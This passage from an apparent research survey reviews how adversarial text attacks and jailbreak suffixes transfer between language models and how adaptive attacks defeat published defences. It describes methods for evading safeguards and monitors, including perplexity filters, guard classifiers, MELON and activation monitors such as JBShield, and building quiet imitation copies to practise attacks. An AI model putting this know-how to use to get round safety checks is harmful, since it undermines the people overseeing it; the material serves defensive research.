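| Sentence pairs: InferSent | 84.3% | 3.5% | 49.4%, 58.2% |
| Sentence pairs: ESIM | 86.5% | 5.1% | 54.6%, 62.7% |
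| Sentence pairs: BERT | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.3%, 67.7% |

TextFooler fooled every model when run against it directly, but the texts it produced for one film-review classifier mostly failed to fool the others. Texts made for the convolutional network left BERT's accuracy within a percentage point of normal. Transfer looks stronger on sentence-pair tasks, but some of it is probably spurious. Swapping a word in these tasks can easily change the right answer, and every competent model will then give the new answer and appear to have been fooled.

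Jin and colleagues concluded that texts made to fool BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best, but their own figures give little support for this. Four of the six target models allow a comparison between BERT's texts and texts made to fool another model, and BERT's were more effective against only one of the four.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, studied what makes texts that fool one classifier also fool another. They used PWWS and the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues to attack 63 classifiers of news topics and film reviews. Some classifiers are easier to fool than others, which would distort a simple comparison of transfer rates. To correct for this, they trained two versions of each classifier that differed only in their random starting point, and measured how often texts that fooled one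 also fooled the other. They then changed one property of the source model at a time and measured how far transfer fell below this baseline.

With the PWWS attack on news items, transfer fell by 28.6 percentage points when the source and target models split text differently, for example into characters instead of words. Different architectures reduced it by 19.7 points, different word embeddings by 8.5, and different numbers of layers by 6.6. These four properties ranked in the same order for both datasets and both attacks, although none changed transfer by more than 5 points under the genetic search.

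Transfer also depended on direction. Texts that fooled LSTMs fooled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, while texts that fooled BERT-family models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. The gap arose because BERT models were harder to fool, not because texts made for them transferred unusually well, since texts made for bidirectional LSTMs fooled LSTMs slightly more often than those made for BERT models. Yuan and colleagues think BERT models are harder to fool because they spread their attention over more of a text's words, while simpler networks rely on a few.

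An attacker can compensate for these differences by developing the attack on several models at once. Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores of a small group of classifiers and attacked the average. The resulting texts transferred better than those made for a single model, but the gains slowed once the group grew beyond six.

### Rules and triggers that exploit the training data

Yuan and colleagues also used the same group of models to find word-replacement rules, which are more portable than altered texts. For each training text, they tried every allowed synonym for every word and recorded how much the group's scores changed. They then averaged the results to get a list of rules for each label. An attacker can apply the strongest rules to any new text without querying the target.

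The rules could change up to 30% of a text's words. On news items they fooled the 63 classifiers 69.0% of the time on average, about as often as PWWS, which had to query the target about 176 times per text. On film reviews the figures were 87.7% for the rules and 92.0% for PWWS. The rules fooled BERT less often, 33.0% of the time on news. Some of the successes are doubtful for the reasons that apply to all synonym attacks. For example, one rule for positive reviews replaces "average" with "mediocre", which many readers would consider harsher.

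Yuan and colleagues then built rules without a neural network, using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word appears with a label than chance would predict. These rules fooled the classifiers 39.6% of the time on news and 79.0% of the time on film reviews. On film reviews, an attacker with only the training data could therefore achieve most of the success of an attacker with six trained models.

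Universal triggers, short strings that cause an error on any input, also transferred between models. Wallace and colleagues chose single words by attacking two sentence-pair models, then tried the words on a third model with different embeddings. On pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, each of the five best words cut the third model's accuracy from 90.88% to about 1% or less. On average, it lost slightly more accuracy than the two models used to choose the words. The words exploited a quirk of the dataset, in which "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction. Among other words picked purely for that association, "no" cut one model's accuracy to 2.26% and "tv" cut it to 1.45%.

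Triggers for reading comprehension transferred less reliably. They had to make a model give a particular false answer. The trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on its original model, 21.9% on a different architecture and 4.2% on a version with different embeddings. Word associations explained only part of why these triggers worked. Some of the words in them helped only against the original model. Wallace and colleagues queried a new model to decide which words to delete from a "where" trigger, and the trigger's success on that model rose from 30.7% to 51.3%. Triggers transferred much better between sizes of GPT-2. One built on the smallest version drew explicitly racist statements in 63% of samples from that version and 58% of samples from one three times as large.

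Triggers can also transfer between models trained on different datasets. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), natural-sounding triggers built for an LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. They lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on a different collection of film reviews by 18% to 34%. However, both collections were about films and would have had many of the same word associations.

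### GCG suffixes on closed models in 2023

Transfer between classifiers trained on one dataset is weak evidence of transfer to commercial chat models, whose developers choose their own data and training methods. Zou and colleagues' results with GCG were therefore surprising. They built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model. They then added the suffixes to 388 new harmful requests, which they sent to five closed models.

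| Closed model | No attack | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | At least one prompt works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the three suffixes worked, or all three joined together. PaLM 2's figures are also raised by sampling eight responses to each prompt, where the other models gave one. These ways of counting favor the attack, but they are realistic, since an attacker can easily send four prompts.

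The suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests to GPT-4, so trying several helped less than one might expect. The joined suffix worked on 24.2% of requests. If its successes had been independent of those in the table's two middle columns, at least one of the three would have worked on about 65% of requests. Even with all four prompts, at least one worked on only 46.9%. A longer search could also make transfer worse. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of GCG's 500 steps and fell during the second, as the suffix became more closely fitted to the practice models.

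All five models are from 2023, and these rates don't measure transfer to current systems. The notes to a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast interview, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, describe jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but this is probably the 2023 result retold and not new evidence. The guest, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI, is one of Zou's co-authors on the GCG paper, and the notes mention no other study of transfer.

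### Where the suffixes failed

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the same kind of transfer on 13 open models. They used the same three combinations of practice models as Zou and colleagues and built three suffixes with each. They measured how much adding a suffix to a request raised the success rate, and they judged responses with a classifier called Llama-Guard instead of searching for refusal phrases.

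Six of the 13 models were trained for safety on preference data, using either reinforcement learning from human feedback or a simpler method, direct preference optimisation. Suffixes almost never transferred to these six, and on three of them the average rise was zero. Transfer to the other seven was inconsistent but sometimes substantial. Building the suffixes on preference-trained models didn't help either. Those built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa, even though the two models belong to the same family.

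The suffixes may have failed to transfer because they work only on the model they were built on, or because the search never found good suffixes, and the experiment can't fully separate these causes. The suffixes that Meade and colleagues built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average, which left very little to transfer. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% on the smaller Llama 2 with the same method, GCG, and *Claudini* has since produced much stronger search algorithms. Meade and colleagues say that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, but they don't claim that none exist.

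Preference training can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 had it too, yet Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer of attacks to GPT-3.5, and they found little transfer to GPT-4. Something about the relation between the practice model and the target must also matter.

Algorithms have transferred more reliably than the strings they produce, though not perfectly. TextFooler worked on every classifier in Jin and colleagues' experiments. GCG worked well on some chat models but badly on others that Meade and colleagues tested. In *Claudini*, algorithms that agents developed on random text later broke an unrelated model from Meta. But an attacker can reuse an algorithm only with the access it requires. GCG and its successors need the target's gradients, while TextFooler needs the target's confidence scores and, against BERT, over a thousand queries for an average film review.

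### Templates that outlive a model

Hand-written jailbreak templates can also transfer between models. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, reported tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The model refused all the testers' direct requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The testers then reused, unchanged, a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It succeeded on every request, with about 15 minutes' effort. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were not the empty kind that inflated earlier success rates.

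The old template transferred almost completely to DeepSeek, which shows that DeepSeek had not fixed a publicly known weakness. Struppek and colleagues also wrote two new attacks, one that claims special authority for the user and one that fills in the start of the model's response, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. When nearly every attack works on a model, the success of an old template doesn't show that it shares a particular weakness with the earlier model.

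Templates do not work on every model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up against its attacks, while two other leading models broke for under $300 each. Once a template is public, a developer can also train the next model to refuse it, a weakness that search algorithms do not share.

### Competing explanations

Researchers explain transfer in three main ways, and the explanations make different predictions.

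If shared training data causes transfer, an attacker should be able to find transferable strings from the data alone, and transfer should weaken when two models learn from different text. The "nobody" trigger and Yuan and colleagues' word counts fit this explanation closely. The explanation works less well for chat models, because no one has found simple word counts that predict which jailbreak will work.

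If shared features cause attacks to transfer, two models may have the same weaknesses even when trained on different data, because the same language patterns are useful to both and they come to represent text in similar ways. Transfer should then depend on how similarly the models represent text, including text unrelated to safety.

The remaining possible explanation is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. If it is the cause, attacks should transfer well between a student model and its teacher. Zou and colleagues raised this possibility because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. It would explain why their suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 and poorly on Claude 2. But PaLM 2 had no such link to Vicuna, and the suffixes succeeded on 66.0% of requests to it, which distillation doesn't explain even after allowing for PaLM 2's extra responses.

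In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the shared-features account on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model. They scored each response from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT's grader. They measured a prompt's strength on a model by its average score over the ten responses, and counted the prompt as successful on a target model if at least one response scored 0.5 or higher.

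To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's internal representation of every instruction, taken four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of models A and B is then

similarity(A, B) = (neighbour pairs found in both A and B) / (neighbour pairs found in A or B)

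Two models score 1 if their representations match completely on which instructions are alike, and 0 if they never match. The measure ignores the scale and orientation of the representations, so it can compare models of different sizes. Because the instructions are harmless, the score also shouldn't reflect the models' refusal training.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a prompt that failed on the target. Random guessing gives 0.5. No pair of very similar models had a low score, but some dissimilar pairs also had high scores, so similarity was sufficient for good prediction but not necessary. The relation between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least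 14 billion parameters.

This result supports the shared-features explanation but doesn't rule out the other two. Similar models often come from the same developer and learn from overlapping data, or one learns from the other, so all three explanations predict roughly this pattern. AUROC also measures ranking, not how often attacks succeed. If only a few prompts worked on the target, and they were also the strongest on the source, AUROC would be close to 1 even though almost every attack failed.

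*One Leak Away* (2025) reports a related result within a single family of models. Small classifiers were trained to predict, from the internal representations of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which jailbreaks would also work on fine-tuned (further trained) versions of it. Classifiers that used representations from the middle layers onwards were right about 75% of the time or more on a fine-tuned version left out of their training. An attacker could use such predictions to choose the most promising prompts before sending any to the target.

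### Practising on a copy

Distillation is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because a researcher can distill one model into another and see whether attacks transfer better between them. An attacker can also do this on purpose.

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied three commercial translation systems, Google, Bing and Systran. They sent English sentences to each service and trained a separate model on the German translations it returned. The training set had about 4.5 million sentences, and they estimated that the data could cost an attacker as little as $10. On a standard news test, each copy scored within 0.6 BLEU of the original.

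They then attacked the copies with the gradient method used to find universal triggers. One attack changed a few words of the English so that a chosen German word flipped to its opposite. Another scrambled an offensive sentence into nonsense that still produced the same offensive translation. Each worked on the copies at least 77% of the time. When Wallace, Stern and Song sent the successful attacks to the real services, 12% to 23% of the word flips worked, as did 11% to 17.5% of the nonsense inputs. In one case, changing 100°F to 102°F in a plea for help made Google translate the temperature as 22°C.

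Attacks built on a model trained on ordinary public translations transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks built on the copy. Copying helped, but most attacks still failed, even though the copies translated almost as well as the originals. Matching a model's output on ordinary text does not reproduce all its errors on unusual text.

A few attacks transferred much better than the average. One phrase, added after an English sentence, was meant to make the translator leave out the phrase and whatever came after it, and it worked on Bing for 76 of 100 sentences. An attacker needs only one string like this, so an average transfer rate can understate the danger.

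Chat models gave a similar result. Angell and colleagues trained three open models (the students) on answers that three others (the teachers) gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the students' ability to refuse, they added refusals that each student had generated before training. Similarity between student and teacher rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. New GCG suffixes built on the students also worked better on the teachers.

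This is close to the test that Zou and colleagues had proposed, but with open models in place of closed ones. Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit the way models represent text in general, and not just gaps in safety training. The result favours that view, since the students learned nothing about how their teachers handled harmful requests. However, the training also changed which prompts were strong on the student. If it left fewer strong prompts, and those happened to be strong on most models, measured transfer would improve even if the student did not especially resemble the teacher. The suffixes built afresh on each student are therefore better evidence than the fixed set of prompts.

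A copy can also be a poor stand-in for the original model. Meade and colleagues trained a plain Llama 2 model on answers from the Llama 2 chat model. The copy refused harmful requests almost as consistently as the original but was much easier to break with GCG, which succeeded within a few steps. An attacker who practises on such a copy may stop at a suffix that is too weak to transfer to the original.

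### Open weights and secrecy

Releasing a model's weights exposes that model more than any other, because anyone can run a gradient attack on it directly instead of relying on transfer. Struppek and colleagues point out that the developer can't patch copies already downloaded. A company that hosts the model can put a guard classifier in front of it, but someone who runs a private copy won't use one.

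Related models are the next most exposed. If a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private, attackers can still practise on the public original, and *One Leak Away* suggests that they can predict which attacks will transfer. The DeepSeek case shows that a weakness can also pass from one release to the next. Testing a new model against every public jailbreak for its predecessors takes very little effort, and a developer who skips this is relying on attackers not to try the same jailbreaks.

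Any one open release poses less danger to an unrelated closed model. In 2023, exact attack strings transferred to some closed models but hardly at all to Claude 2, and Meade and colleagues found such transfer unreliable even among open models. Open weights give an attacker a capable starting point for building a copy of the target, but many such models are already available, so withholding one more would change little unless it were unusually similar to the target.

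Keeping a model's design secret gives limited protection. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that attacks transfer somewhat less well when the attacker doesn't know how the target splits text into tokens, but that developing them on a varied group of models recovers part of the loss. An attacker can also copy a model without knowing its design. In a laboratory test, Wallace, Stern and Song trained an imitation of a machine translation model, using a different architecture and text from a different source. The copy scored 33.8 BLEU, against the original's 34.6.

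A provider can try to make its outputs less useful for copying its model. Wallace, Stern and Song had their translator generate 100 alternative translations of each sentence and return one that would mislead a model trained on it. In a laboratory test, this cut the transfer of nonsense attacks from 38% to 27%, but it lowered translation quality somewhat and required a good deal of extra computation. The defense couldn't have eliminated transfer, because even two models trained on separate halves of the same data shared 11.5% of their successful attacks.

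Attackers are harder to detect when they are building a copy of a model than when they are trying jailbreaks on it. Angell and colleagues' student models needed only answers to harmless instructions, so a monitor that looks for harmful requests would flag nothing until the attacker sent the finished prompts. Limits on bulk use would slow the attacker down, but 52,000 questions is a modest number for a business customer. A developer can measure the risk in advance by training a copy on its own model's harmless answers, attacking the copy with full access, and counting how many of the successful prompts also work on the original.

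## Retests of published defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, often on a fixed collection of known attacks, called a static test set. A weak defence can score well on such a test because its developers built it around those attacks, or because the underlying model already resists them. It can also score well by disrupting how a particular attack searches for inputs that make the model fail, without removing those inputs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the method against the particular defence, so a weak defence is unlikely to withstand it for any of these reasons.

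For years, researchers published image defences that failed when others retested them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting attacked images. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that many defences only stalled the optimiser that searched for attacks, and that a modified optimiser got past them. Tramèr and colleagues broke another group of defences in 2020 with attacks tailored to each one. Schwinn and colleagues count over 50 defences from leading conferences that such studies broke, often with standard methods of the time. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, describe adversarial training as the strongest defence from those years, though it protects against only a narrow class of attacks. Unsound tests were still appearing in 2024, when Carlini, in *yet another broken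 defense*, reduced the accuracy of a new image defence to 0% by changing one line of its evaluation code, then broke the repaired version in the same way.

### Text classifiers under one protocol

The nearest equivalent for text classifiers is *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which compared eleven word-substitution defences under the same tests instead of trying to break each in turn. Earlier papers had allowed attackers different synonyms, numbers of queries and shares of words changed, so their scores weren't comparable.

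The classifiers were versions of BERT that sorted news items by topic or judged IMDB film reviews. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts of each kind with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-ATTACK. An attack could choose from up to 50 substitutes per word, change up to 30% of a news item or 10% of a review, and query the classifier up to 50 times per word of text.

Several of the defences train a classifier to give the same answer whichever synonym of a word appears, and their developers had trained them on the attacker's own synonyms. Li and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender different synonym lists. Under the TextFooler attack, an undefended news classifier classified 19.1% of texts correctly. The DNE defence raised this to 44.9% when the defender had the attacker's list but only 28.7% when it didn't, so most of the gain came from knowing in advance which words the attacker would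 use.

Another defence, SAFER, makes many copies of a text with randomly chosen synonyms, classifies them all and combines the results. Accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when SAFER averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it counted votes. Li and colleagues don't treat the higher figure as real robustness. TextFooler relies on changes in the correct label's score. With voting, the copies nearly always agree, so the score hardly moves until the label flips, and the attack discards words that might have helped. An attack that needs only the final label might still succeed, as Boucher and colleagues' hidden-character attack did on other classifiers.

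### Training on old attacks and on new ones

Defences that train on attacks differ in when they create the attacks. The simpler approach is to attack the classifier once, add the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and retrain it. These texts then stay fixed while the classifier changes. They also cover very few of the possible alterations, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

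The alternative is to search for a new attack on the current classifier at every training step. A full search over words would be slow, so methods such as PGD-K and FreeLB shift the words' embeddings instead. Let X be a text's embeddings, y its correct label, δ the shift and θ the classifier's weights. Training then solves

minimise over θ: average over (X, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ; θ), y) ]

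The inner maximum is the shift of size ε or less that raises the loss most, which the program approximates with a few steps along the gradient. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the shifted embeddings. These embeddings don't have to match real words, so the defender doesn't have to guess which synonyms or algorithm the attacker will use.

| Training | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-ATTACK | Reviews, TextFooler | Reviews, BERT-ATTACK |
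|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Fixed list of attacks | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

The table gives accuracy under attack. On news items, which average 44 words, the fixed list did better than FreeLB against TextFooler and about as well against BERT-ATTACK. On reviews, which average 208 words, it helped much less, adding less than two points against BERT-ATTACK. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own variant, which drops the limit ε and takes more steps, so it trains on stronger attacks. It also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered text. The benefit of a stronger search during training fits two other results. In the older HotFlip work, training on a quick attack left much of the weakness in place, and Howe and colleagues later succeeded with repeated rounds of fresh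 attacks.

These percentages do not measure robust accuracy. Li and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to each defence, so a determined attacker could probably push the figures lower. But TextFooler and similar attacks often change a text's meaning, so some of the predictions counted as errors are not really errors. The differences between methods are more informative than the percentages themselves, although the winning method is the researchers' own.

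### The first filters for chat models

Soon after GCG appeared in 2023, Jain and colleagues took the standard kinds of defence from image research and tested them on small open chat models. They tried a detector, two ways of rewriting the input, and adversarial training.

The detector was a perplexity filter. For a prompt of n tokens, it computes

log-perplexity = −(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

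and blocks the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. GCG suffixes are gibberish, so the filter caught practically all of them. A stricter version applied a threshold to every stretch of ten tokens, so that a long fluent request could not dilute a short burst of nonsense.

Jain and colleagues then adapted GCG by adding perplexity to its loss with a weight α:

L = (1 − α) · L(target) + α · L(perplexity)

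With α = 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one. A larger α made the suffixes useless as jailbreaks. Halving the suffix to ten tokens raised the pass rate to 32%. The stricter filter also blocked about 9% of normal prompts.

The next defence had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the chat model received it, which usually removed the suffix. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix, but the quality of answers to ordinary requests fell by 10% to 15%. On Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix, the defence cut GCG's success rate only from 96% to 88%. An attacker who knows the paraphraser can also search for text that makes it reproduce the suffix. In a test with an open model as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues recovered all ten tokens of a suffix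 this way.

Retokenisation, the mildest defence, splits words into unusual pieces, such as "study" and "ing" for "studying", to break up the exact tokens a suffix relies on. It cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, presumably because the model had learned to refuse requests in their usual tokens.

Jain and colleagues' adversarial training failed to stop GCG. Finding a single GCG suffix could take hours, so they trained on a fixed set of human-written attacks instead. GCG still succeeded about 95% of the time, and when they trained harder against harmful answers, the model repeated the same words in reply to almost everything.

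They concluded that filters worked better for text than they had for images, mainly because text optimisers were weak, and warned that better optimisers could reverse this. That has since happened. The agents in *Claudini* found much stronger gradient attacks, and attackers now also use language models to write fluent prompts, which a perplexity filter would not block.

### Twelve defences retested in 2025

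Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Only two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are defences against jailbreaks. They tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party rather than the user.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best to guide the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues carried out this loop in four ways:

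- Gradient search. They ran GCG with the defence in place, but only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning. An attacking language model wrote a text, received the system's reply and a score, and tried again for up to five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions per case, and training then made its more successful approaches more likely.
- Evolutionary search. A language model rewrote earlier attempts, a second model rated the results from 1 to 10, and a program kept a varied pool of the best. Each search could send up to 800 queries.
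- People. Over 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest with 40 challenges, all of them prompt injections.

| Defence | Aimed at | How it works | Stock attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
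| RPO | Jailbreaks | Adds a protective prompt found by gradient search | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Trains the model to disrupt its own harmful outputs | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | – | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Prompt injection | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Prompt injection | Guard classifier | 15% | 90% |
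| PromptGuard | Prompt injection | Guard classifier | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Prompt injection | Guard classifier | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | Guard classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | – | 100% |
| MELON | Prompt injection | Runs the assistant again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

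The stock attack is a fixed template from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. A dash marks a defence that Nasr and colleagues tested on another benchmark. The AgentDojo figures are for assistants built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

Successful attacks often looked harmless. Many presented the attacker's task as a routine step the assistant had to complete before answering the user. The attacks on StruQ imitated messages from the system's developer. The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the terms of the user's task, so that a model asked to judge a text's sentiment labelled it as spam or normal instead.

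The attacks on MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON flags an injection if the assistant takes the same action when asked only to summarise the material. With Llama 3.3 as the assistant, the evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave it a description of MELON, it soon produced instructions that applied only when the assistant was not summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

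The much-quoted rise in attack success from about 1% to over 95% for prompting defences starts from an unusually low static figure. Static attacks succeeded only 1% of the time against Spotlighting when it was combined with Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% with no defence, so even a static test could show that Spotlighting did very little. On GPT-5 Mini, static attacks never succeeded, so even a useless defence would have got a perfect score, but the evolutionary search broke the undefended model in 75% of cases.

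In Nasr and colleagues' tests on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Both defences therefore made the attack harder within 800 queries, although Nasr and colleagues say that prompting defences offer no more robustness than an undefended model. They expect that an attacker with a larger budget could also reach a high success rate, which is plausible. PIGuard also made the assistant less useful. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

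Jailbreaks found by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and those found by GCG succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors can't explain these figures. But the attacker's score depended partly on the target model's token probabilities, which a user of a closed chat service may not be able to see.

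People did better than the automated search, but it is unclear by how much. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each scenario. But this compares one run of the search with the combined attempts of up to several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

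The raw share of successful submissions in the contest is also a poor measure of a defence. The share fell from 11.1% to 0.4% when MELON was added to one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was added to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers that much. More likely, the challenges with and without it drew different people, or the same people with more practice.

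### Retests in 2026

Later researchers have mostly adopted this approach. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) proposes a defence and assumes the attacker knows everything about it except secret credentials. *AutoPI* (2026) reports attack success as a function of the number of attempts, because a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were allowed.

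*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) is the most detailed retest of a jailbreak defence. JBShield monitors a model's internal activations and flags a prompt only if two signals are both high, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaking. Its developers had tested it against a version of GCG adapted to weaken the toxic signal, and reported a success rate of 0%. Derya and Sunar's stronger adaptation suppresses the activity associated with refusal and also keeps the toxic signal below its threshold, which is enough to avoid detection because JBShield requires both signals. This attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in the best configuration. Against the full system, which also tries to correct the model's response, it succeeded 30.7% of the time.

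An adaptive test is therefore only as good as how well the attack is tailored to the defence, and developers may not be the best people to attack their own defence. This also applies to Derya and Sunar, who propose a replacement that measures the refusal signal at several layers and positions and flags unusual patterns. Their strongest attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times the computation. The result is promising, but nobody else took part in the test, which used suffixes rather than fluent jailbreaks.

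Changing the form of an attack can matter as much as improving the search. *Peer Pressure* (2026) cites a chat model that Wen and colleagues retrained to resist jailbreaks. The success rate of single-message attacks fell from 36.5% to 2.3%, but that of multi-message attacks fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. Testing only single-message attacks would have made the model look almost secure.

Some defences monitor users across many messages and group similar queries to catch an attacker who keeps refining a jailbreak. This is a more elaborate form of the blocking that Hosseini and colleagues suggested in 2017. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) describes attacks that exploit the way these defences group queries. Its tests used the researchers' own implementation, so they don't show how well any deployed system would do.

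Adaptation doesn't always help the attacker much. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested monitors that classify a model's internal activations. Automated optimisation raised jailbreak success from 20% to 26%, and several rounds of adaptation did no better than repeating the first round. We can't tell from these figures whether the monitors are hard to evade or the search was poor.

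Li and colleagues compared defences for classifiers under a single protocol, and similar comparisons now exist for jailbreaks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two, one with 19 attacks and 9 defences and the other with 9 attacks and 9 defences. No defence was consistently best in either.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that static prompt injection attacks no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin and colleagues therefore built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents that refine candidate attacks and share notes and their best results. With Google's safeguards outside the model switched off, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attackers had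 150 queries and in 66% when they had their full budget.

The agents tried to make the assistant take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. Training against harmful actions doesn't help the assistant resist this, so the test isolates its ability to ignore injected instructions. The result is therefore a poor guide to jailbreaks, where the model can refuse a request because it is harmful.

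Kurakin and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks become less effective over time. The only one with public code that they could reproduce had a very low success rate even on the previous generation of models. Success rates measured in 2025 are likewise evidence about the defences and models of that year, and running the same attacks unchanged on a new model would be another static test.

Simple code can sometimes protect a secret better than a model can. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used more than 20,000 adaptive attacks to test nine ways of keeping secrets. Every method that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary application code checked the output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This defence doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, because a program can search for a known secret far more easily than for dangerous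 help, which has no fixed wording.

Other prompt-injection defences restrict what an assistant can do, whatever text it receives. Nasr and colleagues did not test some of these defences because most of the team's attacks would have failed automatically, and they noted that such designs suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these defences still need a strong adaptive test before anyone trusts their low failure rates.

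### The dispute over progress

In February 2025, Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work might fail to produce meaningful progress. Image researchers did not solve the problem even though they had a clear definition of success, a limit on what an attacker could change, and automatic attacks that reliably found failures. Jailbreak researchers started with none of these. A later position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, makes nearly the same argument.

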